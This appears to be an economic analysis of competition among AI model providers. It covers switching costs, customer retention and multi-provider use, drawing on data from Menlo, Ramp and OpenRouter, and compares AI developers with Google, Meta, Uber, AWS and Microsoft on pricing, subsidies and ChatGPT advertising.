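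Buying a model through a cloud company can simplify purchasing. A customer that buys Claude through one cloud company can switch to another and keep the same model. A company that uses Google's cloud can choose between Gemini and Claude through its existing purchasing relationship, but it still has to retest its prompts if it switches models.

A person can sometimes move an assistant's memory by asking it to write down what it has stored about their work, correcting the list and giving it to a new assistant. This carries over preferences and facts well, but the old assistant may leave things out, and a list cannot reproduce months of hidden reasoning. Agents that save their notes in files on the customer's own computers avoid the problem.

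AI can also do much of the reprogramming. A coding agent can read a company's software, change it to suit the new interface and run the tests. Based on Anthropic's example of an hour's coding, 100 hours with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $58, including the fee for running the agent. Even if the work used ten times as many tokens, it would cost about $510. As this work gets cheaper, checking whether the results are right will make up more of the cost of moving, and a company with good saved tests will spend less on that.

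Spellbook, which sells contract-review software that depends heavily on AI models, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a *Forbes* report that Sacra cites.

The table shows how the parts of the property manager's agent differ.

| Part | Can the customer move it? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, but they need adjusting and testing | Customer |
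| Saved tests and lawyers' verdicts | Yes | Customer |
| Fine-tuned version of a closed model | No, though the training examples can move | Provider |
| Tools connected through MCP | Yes, with new credentials and testing | Customer, or the company that runs the tool |
| Tools on the provider's servers | No, the customer needs substitutes | Provider |
| Visible messages and results | Yes, if the customer keeps copies | Customer, if it keeps copies |
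| Hidden reasoning and compacted history | No, even if the customer stores the encrypted items | Provider |
| Saved memory | Partly, as text | Provider, unless the customer stores the notes |
| Security approval | No, the new provider needs its own | Customer's security staff |
| Staff habits | Partly, after a period of adjustment | Customer's employees |
| Minimum commitment | No, the customer owes it until the contract ends | Both, under the contract |

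## How often customers change provider

Surveys suggest that few customers change provider, as would be expected if leaving is as much work for them as it would be for the property manager. But OpenAI's share of business use halved between the end of 2023 and the middle of 2025, so a lot of work was going to other providers.

### One builder in nine

In the summer of 2025, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, surveyed 150 people who make technical decisions about AI applications. Some worked at companies with at least 5,000 employees and others at startups that had raised at least $5 million. Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) reports that over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had moved to another provider.

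Eleven per cent of 150 is about 16 people, so sampling error alone could put the true figure between 6% and 16%. Menlo gives no separate figure for companies that kept their provider and added a second one.

Its market shares changed much more than one would expect from the switching figure. The late 2024 shares come from Menlo's previous report, which Willison (2024) quotes.

| Share of business use | End of 2023 | Late 2024 | Mid-2025 |
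|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 32% |

OpenAI's share fell nine points between late 2024 and mid-2025. If the 11% of builders who switched had left each provider in proportion to its size, about 4% of all builders would have left OpenAI, and a few others would have joined it. Switching at that rate would account for less than half of the fall.

Market growth can explain the rest. Menlo estimates that business spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the same period. Menlo's market shares measure use rather than spending, but if spending was split the same way, OpenAI's sales rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion. OpenAI would then have won only 19% of the new spending, which is enough to lower its share by nine points even if no customer left.

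Menlo concludes that builders change models for performance, not price, but its earlier report is less clear. In 2024, organisations moving to a new model cited security and safety (46%) slightly more often than price (44%) or performance (42%).

### Business payments in 2026

Payment records don't depend on what a manager remembers or chooses to report. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) draws on card and bill payments by more than 50,000 businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the sample had grown to more than 85,000 by the autumn. A business counts as a provider's customer in any month it pays that provider.

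The records lean towards technology companies and miss free use and employees' personal accounts. They also undercount Google, because many companies receive Gemini as part of Google's Workspace office software.

| Share of businesses paying | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
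| July 2026 | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Axios reported in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) that Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in April. OpenAI then gained more than seven points in three months, more than it had lost since December. Some of these shifts may be due to businesses joining Ramp's sample during the year.

### Customers who left and customers who added

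Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that, in the January figures, OpenAI and Anthropic each lost about 4% of their business customers a month. Kharazian reasons that if businesses were replacing OpenAI with Anthropic, OpenAI would have lost customers faster.

That argument is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had more than twice as many customers. At the same rate of departure, OpenAI lost customers equal to about 1.5% of all businesses, compared with 0.7% for Anthropic. If every business that left OpenAI had gone to Anthropic, they would have made up about two-fifths of Anthropic's new customers that month.

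A cancellation rate of 4% a month is not low either. If it continued for a year, 39% of the customers paying at the start would have cancelled. Menlo's figure for switching was lower, at 11%, but Ramp's cancellations also include businesses that dropped a $20 subscription or gave up on AI altogether.

The overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers is better evidence. In January, 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, so at most 21% could have replaced OpenAI with Anthropic. Among all businesses on Ramp, 16% paid both companies, up from 8% a year earlier.

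By spring, some businesses were probably also replacing OpenAI. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the businesses that used either provider used both. Combining that figure with the April shares gives a rough count of each group.

| Share of businesses on Ramp | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | 20% | 9% |
| Both | 16% | 23% |
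| Anthropic only | 4% | 12% |
| Either or both | 40% | 44% |

The share of businesses paying only OpenAI fell by more than half in three months. Many of those businesses added Claude, which explains the growth of the group that pays both companies. But the group paying only Anthropic grew by eight points while the total grew by four, so even if every newcomer chose Anthropic alone, about half of that group's growth came from somewhere else. The most likely source is businesses that dropped OpenAI, though newcomers could also have replaced businesses that stopped paying for either.

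The same Ramp article states that 43% of Anthropic's customers "switched from another GenAI vendor", though some of them may still pay the other vendor. *The Great AI Switching*, an unofficial dashboard of Ramp data, counts customers who used another provider first, whether or not they left it. Their share of Anthropic's customers fell from 78% to 34% between March 2024 and February 2026, as more companies made Claude their first AI purchase.

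### Newcomers and new work

In early December 2025, companies buying AI for the first time spent 60% of their money on OpenAI and 40% on Anthropic. By mid-March 2026, Anthropic's share was over 73%, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). These buyers had no prompts to rewrite and no stored conversations to lose, so lock-in cannot explain their choice.

New AI buyers were too few to account for Anthropic's rise. Between January and October 2026, the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by ten points, from 46.8% to 56.8%, while the share paying Anthropic rose by 25 points. Even if every additional AI buyer had chosen Anthropic, at least 15 points would have come from businesses that were already buying AI. By October, at least 28.6% of businesses paid both companies, because the two companies' shares add up to 28.6 points more than the 56.8% paying for any AI.

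A rival can also win business when customers start using AI for new kinds of work, even if they don't move their existing work. Kharazian reports that customer support took 13.3% of the AI spending Ramp classified by department in October, up from 0.8% in June. A company that starts using AI for support chooses a model for that job from scratch, whatever its programmers use. Anthropic gained from coding in the same way earlier, when Claude had 42% of the code-generation market in Menlo's 2025 survey and OpenAI had 21%.

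In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's share probably fell mainly because of new work. In early 2026, Anthropic grew mainly because OpenAI's customers started paying both companies, and some then stopped paying OpenAI.

A provider can gain more customers than a rival while spending on its models grows more slowly. In October, Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.1 percentage points and OpenAI's did not rise, but businesses on Ramp increased their token spending by 2.1% with OpenAI and by only 0.5% with Anthropic. If a company moved most of its work to OpenAI, as Spellbook did with much of its model spending, but kept a small Claude account, it would still be counted as a customer of both.

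### Staying with a provider but buying a cheaper model

Menlo found in 2025 that builders moved quickly to each new model. Claude 4 Sonnet had 45% of Anthropic's users within a month of its release. Businesses adopted the most expensive models more slowly in 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Claude Fable 5, in its first month, accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost half as much and accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's figures come from businesses that use its tool for managing token spending. These businesses are more technical than Ramp's other customers, so Fable's share was probably lower elsewhere.

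Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the growth in volume in August came mostly from cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. Very few businesses were leaving for open-weight models. Only 6.4% of businesses that bought AI used the routing and hosting platforms that offer open-weight models, and those platforms also sell closed ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* also found no visible loss of OpenAI or Anthropic customers to cheaper Chinese models.

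A provider can keep a customer and still earn less from it. The effective price that businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68, partly because providers cut prices and partly because customers chose cheaper models.

### Following users on OpenRouter

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether people stay with a model. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, analysed records of requests totalling more than 100 trillion tokens. The records cover about two years, and the analysis concentrates on the 13 months to November 2025. They include which model handled each request, when, and how many tokens it used, but not what the user wrote.

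Retention here means the share of a model's users from one starting month who used it again in a given later month. If 1,000 people first used a model in June and 400 of them used it in November, the June group's retention at month five was 40%. A user who stopped using the model in September and came back in November counts as retained in November, so retention can rise from one month to the next.

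Most groups of people who began using a model in the same month shrank quickly. But about 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using that model at month five. With GPT-4o mini, only the group that started in its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers. No group of Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick users did.

Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" pattern, after Cinderella. They suggest that many users have a task no existing model can do well, and try each new leading model on it. Those who find one that works build their systems around it and stop looking. People who arrive later mostly have tasks that several models can handle, so they switch more easily. If this is right, a developer has only a short time after a release to win lasting customers.

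The retention figures are consistent with that account but do not prove it. The data do not show what anyone was working on, so there was no way to check whether the users who stayed had a task that earlier models had failed at. People who try a model in its first weeks may simply be heavier users who would stay longer with any model. The data end in November 2025, which was month five for the June group, so later groups have no month-five figure to compare. They also do not show whether the 40% stayed for a year.

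DeepSeek's models showed a different pattern, in which some groups of users shrank and then grew again. For example, retention among people who started using DeepSeek R1 in April 2025 rose around month three. The researchers infer that these users tried alternatives and came back because DeepSeek suited their work or budget better. Customers can leave and return this quickly only if switching takes little money or effort.

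### Why OpenRouter's users move easily

OpenRouter's users can switch among hundreds of models by changing the model name in their requests. The service can also send a request to a second model if the first is unavailable. It charges a 5.5% fee when users buy credits.

A company that expects to use only Claude has little reason to pay that fee, since it can buy from Anthropic directly. OpenRouter therefore attracts people who want to compare models, and it makes switching easier for them. Many also use models for entertainment, and roleplay and storytelling made up more than half of the open-weight use in the study. Retention is probably higher among businesses that buy directly from a developer, though the study has no data on them.

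Even so, MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, calls it surprising that older models on OpenRouter often keep users after better ones appear. Testing a replacement may cost more than it seems, applications may depend on one model's particular behavior, or the older model may be better for some jobs. Only the first two explanations are forms of lock-in.

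Tunguz's *The AI Colander* compares the OpenRouter figures with other industries. Business software keeps roughly 90% of its customers for five months, Facebook and Instagram keep closer to 80% of their users, and AI models keep between just under 10% and about 40%. But a software customer who installs the latest version counts as retained, while an OpenRouter user who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor counts as lost. The OpenRouter figures therefore measure loyalty to one model, whereas Menlo measured loyalty to a provider and found that 89% of its respondents stayed with theirs for a year.

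### What happens when a new model appears

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a preliminary paper, uses data from the same service to study where a new model's users come from. It reports that use of a new model grows quickly and settles within weeks. Some releases took users from competing models, while others mainly attracted new use.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that replaced that paper and added records from companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Fradkin also works at Amazon. For each major release on OpenRouter, they compared daily use of the five most popular existing models in the 20 days before and after.

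When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet took users from Claude 3.7 in the same way, although many stayed with the older model. On Azure, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew companies away from the two models that had been most popular there.

By contrast, use of two cheap, fast models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, grew rapidly without any visible fall in the use of other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to classify because, as its use grew, use of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model stopped growing. In a fast-growing market, a model can win new work that would otherwise have gone to its rivals, even if they keep all the work they already had.

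The method has no comparison group that did not get the new model, so other events in the same weeks could affect the result. A 20-day window also misses slower moves, such as a company taking three months to move an agent to another provider. The results are therefore good evidence that customers upgrade quickly within a provider, but weaker evidence that they rarely change provider.

Over longer periods, providers did overtake one another. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens reached 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both in late August. None of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found the same frequent turnover among leading models and developers in a later *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article that uses only OpenRouter data.

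Customers respond less to price than the price differences might suggest. Closed models handle nearly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, even though open-weight models achieve about 90% of closed models' performance and cost 87% less, according to MIT Sloan's description of a study co-written by the economist Frank Nagle.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that when several hosts sell the same open-weight model, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 11% more tokens. That is a small response for an identical product, and it leaves the host's revenue almost unchanged. Some of the response may not come from customers, because OpenRouter's software often chooses the host. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found a much weaker relationship, in which 10% lower prices went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But they did not adjust for quality, and better models tend to be both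 more expensive and more popular.

### Paying several providers and relying on one

A business that pays two providers may still do nearly all its work with one. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Azure's business customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of these companies still relied on a single model for more than 90% of their use, although a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15%. The researchers conclude that most companies using several models are experimenting.

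Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a company using two models there was usually using two from OpenAI. If it also bought Claude through Amazon, the Azure records would not show it. In Ramp's data, more than a quarter of businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the published figures do not include how each business splits its spending. Neither source shows how many companies divide important work between providers.

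A company that runs a tenth of its work on a rival's model has already done part of the setup needed to switch, so it can move more work sooner than a company starting from nothing.

### Loyalty to a product

Some customers are attached to the software in which they use a model, rather than to the model or its developer. Roo Code, a coding app, works with models from many developers. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, the company made it free in Roo Code, which helped the model win a large share of OpenRouter's use within a week. Programmers could try it without learning a new tool. Demirer and colleagues also found that people using the same coding app chose different models at the same time.

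A model developer's own product has the opposite effect. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* compares Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Kharazian considered them roughly comparable in early 2026, with Codex cheaper and arguably ahead on some benchmarks. Yet Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time business buyers who chose between the two companies, even while it limited usage because it was short of computing capacity.

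Kharazian suggests that Claude had become fashionable, and mentions a pop star and a senator who had recently said they used it. That is weak evidence about how companies buy software. Programmers may have preferred Claude Code for qualities that benchmarks don't measure. If so, Anthropic's advantage came from the product as well as the model.

A company that gets Gemini with Google Workspace is unlikely to change its email system because another developer has a better model, but its staff may still do most of their AI work in Claude. Ramp expects developers with established office software, such as Google and Microsoft, to retain customers better than companies that sell only AI. But these customers stay for the office software, and they bring the developer more AI revenue only if their employees use the model that comes with it.

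## Comparison with search, social media, marketplaces and cloud services

Google and Microsoft can keep AI customers with products they built long before they sold AI. Over many years, those older businesses and others on the internet found ways to earn more from each user. Whether closed AI developers can do the same depends on what each extra hour of use costs them and on why their users stay.

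### How five older businesses earn more from each user

Google and Meta give their main products away and charge advertisers. Facebook's annual revenue per user rose from $5.32 in 2012 to $44.60 in 2023, according to its annual reports, though the later figure includes revenue from Instagram. Meta showed people more advertisements and got better at choosing ones they would respond to. People stay on Facebook largely because their friends are there. Google depends more on habit and on being the default search engine on phones and browsers. It paid $26.3 billion for that position in 2021, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case. Its revenue from search advertising rose from $98 billion in 2019 to $198 billion in 2024.

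Uber and Amazon's marketplace take a share of sales between other people. Uber's drivers supply the car and the fuel, so an extra trip costs Uber mainly insurance and payment processing. Its revenue per monthly customer rose from about $37 in the last quarter of 2019 to $66 in the last quarter of 2023, as customers booked more trips and meals and Uber kept 26% of what they paid instead of 22%. Part of the increase in its share came from new contracts in countries such as Britain that changed how it counts revenue. Amazon's choice of goods attracts shoppers, who in turn attract sellers. Gradient Flow's *The Honeymoon Phase Won’t Last*, an essay in an AI newsletter, says Amazon's seller fees rose from under 20% of sales to over 50%, but gives no source. The higher figure probably includes warehousing, delivery and advertising that sellers buy on top of the commission.

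Netflix can show a film once more for almost nothing, but it has to keep paying for new films. In 2023 it recorded $14.2 billion in content costs on revenue of $33.7 billion. Subscribers can cancel in any month, so Netflix needs new series to keep them. Its average monthly revenue per member in the United States and Canada rose from $12.57 in 2019 to $16.28 in 2023, mostly because of higher fees.

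Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing and charges for use. Each extra hour of computing takes up machines and electricity. Amazon has cut its cloud prices more than 100 times, yet AWS revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $107.6 billion in 2024, when its operating margin was 37%. Customers moved more of their work to AWS, and they stay because their data and software are already there. Until 2024, the big cloud companies also charged departing customers to move their data out.

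Microsoft used to sell each version of Office for a single payment, so it had to persuade owners to buy the next one. It now sells mostly subscriptions. In the year to June 2024, its revenue from business subscriptions to Office grew 16% while the number of seats grew 7%, so revenue per seat rose about 8%. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot AI assistant to the Personal plan and raised the price from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. Companies stay because their staff know the programs and their clients send them Office files.

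| Business | Who pays | Cost of one more use | What holds users | How revenue per user rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and social media (Google, Meta) | Advertisers | Very little | Friends, habit, default settings | More advertisements, better matched to each person |
| Marketplaces (Uber, Amazon) | Buyers and sellers, through a share of each sale | Insurance, delivery, payment processing | Choice of drivers or goods, and sellers' need for shoppers | More purchases and a larger share of each |
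| Streaming (Netflix) | Subscribers | Almost nothing | New films and series | Higher fees |
| Cloud computing (AWS) | Businesses, by use | Machines and electricity | Data, software, contracts | More work moved to the service at falling prices |
| Office software (Microsoft) | Subscribers, formerly buyers of each version | Almost nothing | File formats, staff training | Subscriptions, then more expensive plans |
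| Closed AI developers | Businesses by use, subscribers and, at OpenAI, advertisers | Machines and electricity for every token | Better models, adapted software, stored reasoning | More work per customer at falling token prices |

Cloud computing is the closest match, because AI developers also charge for use, pay for the computing each use requires, and earn more when customers bring more work. But AWS can rent out the same server for five or six years, while an AI developer has to keep replacing its models. Netflix also has to keep replacing its product, but much more slowly. It expects to write off more than 90% of the cost of a typical title within four years, whereas GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for four months.

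### What an extra hour costs and earns

Meta's direct cost of providing its services was $26.0 billion in 2023, or about $6.50 for each of the 3.98 billion people who used its apps every month. If the average person spent half an hour a day on them, each hour of use cost Meta less than 4 cents and brought in about 19 cents. An additional hour would cost less than the average, because Meta already has the staff and most of the equipment.

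In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with Claude Fable 5.2 costs the customer $1.00. At the 85% gross margin that Anthropic's accounts imply for early 2026, serving that hour costs about 15 cents. At its 2025 margin of about 40%, it would cost 60 cents. Anthropic earns more from the hour than Meta does from an hour of use, but Anthropic's customer has to decide that the hour is worth a dollar, a decision Facebook users never make. Many real tasks also use far more tokens than Anthropic's example, and the cost of serving them rises in proportion.

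Meta earns advertising revenue even when someone scrolls out of boredom, whereas a developer that charges by the token earns only from work that a customer considers worth buying. If the customer pays a flat subscription, an extra hour of use within the limit adds to the developer's costs but not its revenue. Advertising cannot cover the cost of an agent that works alone overnight, because nobody is there to see the ads.

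Revenue per user at an AI developer is therefore more exposed to a disappointing release. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Insiders blamed customers who had not increased their spending, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Both articles draw on the *Wall Street Journal*'s anonymous sources. Facebook's revenue per user, by contrast, fell in only one year between 2012 and 2023, and Meta did not need to rebuild its product several times a year.

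### Who benefits when another user joins

A product has a network effect if each new user makes it more useful to the others. A person who joins Facebook gives friends another reason to log in. In a given city, more Uber riders attract more drivers, which shortens everyone's wait. A new GPT-6.2 Astra user does not improve a lease checker that a property manager runs on the model.

Lee (2026), in *How to think about AI company finances*, argues that investors fund large early losses at technology companies because technology markets often have one big winner. He mentions network effects and economies of scale as reasons why the leading search engine or online retailer earns far more than its rivals. AI developers have economies of scale, since a developer with more customers can spread the cost of training over more tokens. But a market with economies of scale can still support several large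 companies. Among businesses that use Ramp, similar numbers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and many pay both.

Users could help one another indirectly if their conversations made the next model better, which would give OpenAI, with more than a billion weekly users, a growing advantage. But while providers often train on consumers' conversations unless people opt out, they usually leave out data from business and API customers unless they opt in, as Gradient Flow observes. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from those customers, so its best-paying users probably contribute little training data. The lead in model quality has also changed hands too often for a large audience to have been decisive, though such an audience could still help a developer in areas that general benchmarks do not measure.

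Programmers also write tutorials and tools for a popular model, and new employees may already know how to use it. Some of that benefit spreads to rivals, because a tool connection built on MCP works with several providers' models. Sharing a model can bring a larger benefit within one company. If 40 lawyers share projects and instructions in Claude, the forty-first gains by using it too. This is a reason for that company to use one system throughout, but not for other companies to choose the same one.

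### The argument that AI firms will subsidise first and charge later

Axios argued in March 2026 that AI companies were attracting users with low prices that would not last, as Uber and Amazon had done. Uber, the usual example, accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023, as Sevilla and colleagues note. Investors' money kept fares low while Uber competed for riders and drivers. Uber also ended some of its most expensive price wars by selling its businesses in China, Russia and Southeast Asia to local rivals for shares in those companies. By 2023 it had fewer rivals, more bookings and a larger share of each fare.

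In a 2023 essay, the writer Cory Doctorow described how online platforms decay, a process he calls enshittification. A platform first treats its users well, often at a loss. Once they find it hard to leave, the platform makes their experience worse to benefit its business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. When the business customers depend on it too, the platform takes the gains for its shareholders. In his account, Facebook first showed people their friends' posts, then filled their feeds with advertisements and publishers' articles, and finally made publishers pay to reach readers who had chosen to follow them.

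Both accounts apply only when users find it hard to leave and the company can afford to wait. Doctorow's also requires a platform that stands between two groups and can move value from one to the other. Anthropic sells directly to the people and companies that use Claude, so it has no second group to favour at their expense. OpenAI gained a second group, advertisers, when it started selling advertisements.

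The main reply to the subsidy argument is that a company can grow out of its losses if its gross margin is positive. Lee compares Amazon with MoviePass, an American service that let subscribers see one film a day in cinemas for $9.95 a month. Amazon lost money for its first nine years, but it generally sold goods for more than it paid for them, so it could become profitable by growing. Its gross margin in 2001 was 21%. MoviePass paid cinemas the full ticket price, so each new subscriber who went often increased its losses. In the first half of 2018 it took in $121 million from subscribers and spent $313 million on tickets, a gross margin of −159%.

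Like MoviePass, Anthropic at first sold its service for less than it cost to provide. Its gross margin was −94% in 2024, according to PitchBook figures that Axios cites, so it spent $1.94 to earn each dollar. By the first half of 2026 the margin was strongly positive and the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion, as Mowshowitz notes, even though its token prices had fallen. The subsidy ended without the price rise that the argument predicts, because running models became much cheaper and customers bought more. Gradient Flow considers API prices probably below the cost of inference, like early Uber fares. Anthropic's accounts contradict that for its business as a whole, although it could still lose money on a particular model or discounted contract.

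Flat-rate subscriptions fit the argument better. SemiAnalysis ran long coding and agent tasks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans until it reached the weekly limits. It concluded that a fully used $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI covers its costs only if the average subscriber uses less than 1.5% of the allowance. If the $14,000 is based on API prices, and OpenAI's gross margin on paying customers is still about 66%, the real cost is nearer $4,800 and the break-even point about 4%. Most people use far less than their limit, but agents make it easy to use all of it, which could leave the developer with a loss.

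A developer can respond by tightening the limits or by charging heavy users for their tokens. Anthropic is already moving customers to paying for tokens by removing the usage allowance from its older Enterprise contracts as they renew. For a company whose programmers used the whole allowance, this works like a price rise after an introductory offer, and it is the clearest case so far of an AI developer subsidising use and then charging for it. Prices fell for customers who were already paying by the token.

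OpenAI still depends on outside money. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion in 2025 and, according to Landymore, $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its losses in those five quarters exceed Uber's entire deficit, although operating losses and accumulated net losses are not quite the same measure. OpenAI spends the money mainly on research and free users, since it earns a gross profit overall. It could not recover these losses by raising prices alone, because its third-quarter revenue was a little over $10 billion and it would have had to more than double its prices without losing any customers to break even. It has time to find other income, however. According to Forlini, it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion, enough for almost three more years at that pace.

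Some companies have raised API prices sharply. Gradient Flow mentions Twitter, which ended free access to its API, and Google Maps. In 2018 Google raised the price of 1,000 interactive maps from 50 cents to $7. Twitter was the only source of its users' posts, and few rivals had maps as complete as Google's. Companies that buy AI models, however, have several close substitutes, including open-weight models that no single provider can withdraw or reprice. A price rise like Google's would become a much greater risk if one developer took a lasting lead or most of its rivals ran out of money.

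### Old versions that compete with new ones

Unlike Uber, a company that sells software outright competes with the copies it has already sold. *Upgrades, Tradeins, and Buybacks* (Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, 1998) analyses this problem for a monopolist that sells a durable product and later brings out a better one. An owner of the old version will pay only for the improvement, while a new customer will pay for the whole product. The seller therefore wants to charge them different prices, and its ability to do so depends on whether it knows who already owns the old version.

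Suppose an office program is worth $100 a year to each customer, and in its second year the seller releases a version worth $130. In the first year, 100 customers buy the program for $200 because they expect to use it for two years. In the second year, 50 new customers would pay up to $130 for the new version. Existing owners would pay only $30, because they can keep using their old copies for free.

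| What the seller does | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells copies, and charges everyone $130 for the new version | $20,000 | $6,500 | $26,500 |
| Sells copies, and offers owners a $30 upgrade | $20,000 | $9,500 | $29,500 |
| Hosts the program for a yearly fee and withdraws the old version | $10,000 | $19,500 | $29,500 |

The upgrade discount brings in $3,000 more than a single price, but the seller must be able to tell owners from new customers. Hosting brings in the same total without a discount, because nobody has an old copy to fall back on. It is also easier to sell, since customers do not have to pay in the first year for a second year they may not want. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1972 that a seller of durable goods is always tempted to cut the price later to reach more buyers, and that customers who expect this will wait. He noted that a company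 that rents has much less reason to cut its price, because doing so would also reduce what it earns from existing customers.

Closed AI developers host their models and customers never hold a copy of the weights, so a developer can withdraw an old model and move everyone to the new one. Old models take little business from new ones anyway, because most customers move to each new release quickly.

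The example assumes that customers have no alternative supplier. A developer can withdraw its own old model, but not an open-weight model that matches it. Suppose other hosts offer an equivalent of the old office program for $20 a year. Customers would then pay at most $50 for the new version, which is the $20 price of the substitute plus $30 for the improvement. Hosting would bring in only $7,500 in the second year, or $17,500 in all. Once an open-weight model matches its old model, a closed developer is in almost the same position as a software company whose customers all own the previous version.

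Withdrawing old models can also lose sales, because some customers need only the cheaper capability and would leave rather than pay for a better one. Anthropic keeps Sonnet and Opus on sale below Fable for much the same reason that Microsoft sells several Office plans. But an old model, unlike an old Office plan, takes up computing capacity that a newer one might use more profitably, so the developer has a reason to retire it even if it doesn't plan to raise prices.

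### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI has many more non-paying users than Anthropic, so it has a larger cost to recover by other means. Microsoft had already put advertisements in its Copilot chatbot when OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The first advertisers in ChatGPT each committed at least $200,000, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

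OpenAI shows advertisements in ChatGPT to logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not to subscribers to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It shows none to people who say they are under 18, or whom it judges to be, and none next to sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It matches each advertisement to the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but cannot see conversations. Free users can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

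#### What free users cost

Sevilla and colleagues estimate from press reports that serving free users cost OpenAI about $4 billion in 2025. That is about $4.40 for each of the nearly 900 million people who used ChatGPT weekly by December. The cost per free user was higher, because the 900 million includes subscribers and fewer people used ChatGPT for most of the year.

OpenAI can recover this cost when free users subscribe. A year of the $20-a-month Plus plan brings in $240. At a gross margin of 66%, that leaves about $158, enough to cover around 36 free users. Sevilla and colleagues call the free service OpenAI's main way of advertising its own products, and they think the company counted some of the cost as marketing.

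Advertisements shown to other free users can recover this cost. *Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) compares the cost of a chatbot answer, less than a cent, with an advertising price of $25 per thousand views, or 2.5 cents a view. If an answer costs a full cent, advertisements next to two answers in five would cover the cost of all five. At the same price, OpenAI would need to show each person about 180 advertisements a year, roughly one every two days, to recover $4.40. OpenAI now charges for most campaigns by click or by result, so its income per view may be quite different.

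#### What the advertisements earn

OpenAI's advertising business reached an annualized $1 billion in less than 200 days, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August. By then tens of thousands of advertisers were using it. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the annualized figure at $2 billion before the November holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure extrapolates from one of the busiest shopping periods of the year, so the $2 billion figure, about 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, is a better guide.

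OpenAI will collect much less than that in 2026. If advertising revenue rose steadily between those figures, it will total a little under $1 billion for the year, or less than 3% of the $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI expects. That would cover less than a quarter of what free users cost in 2025.

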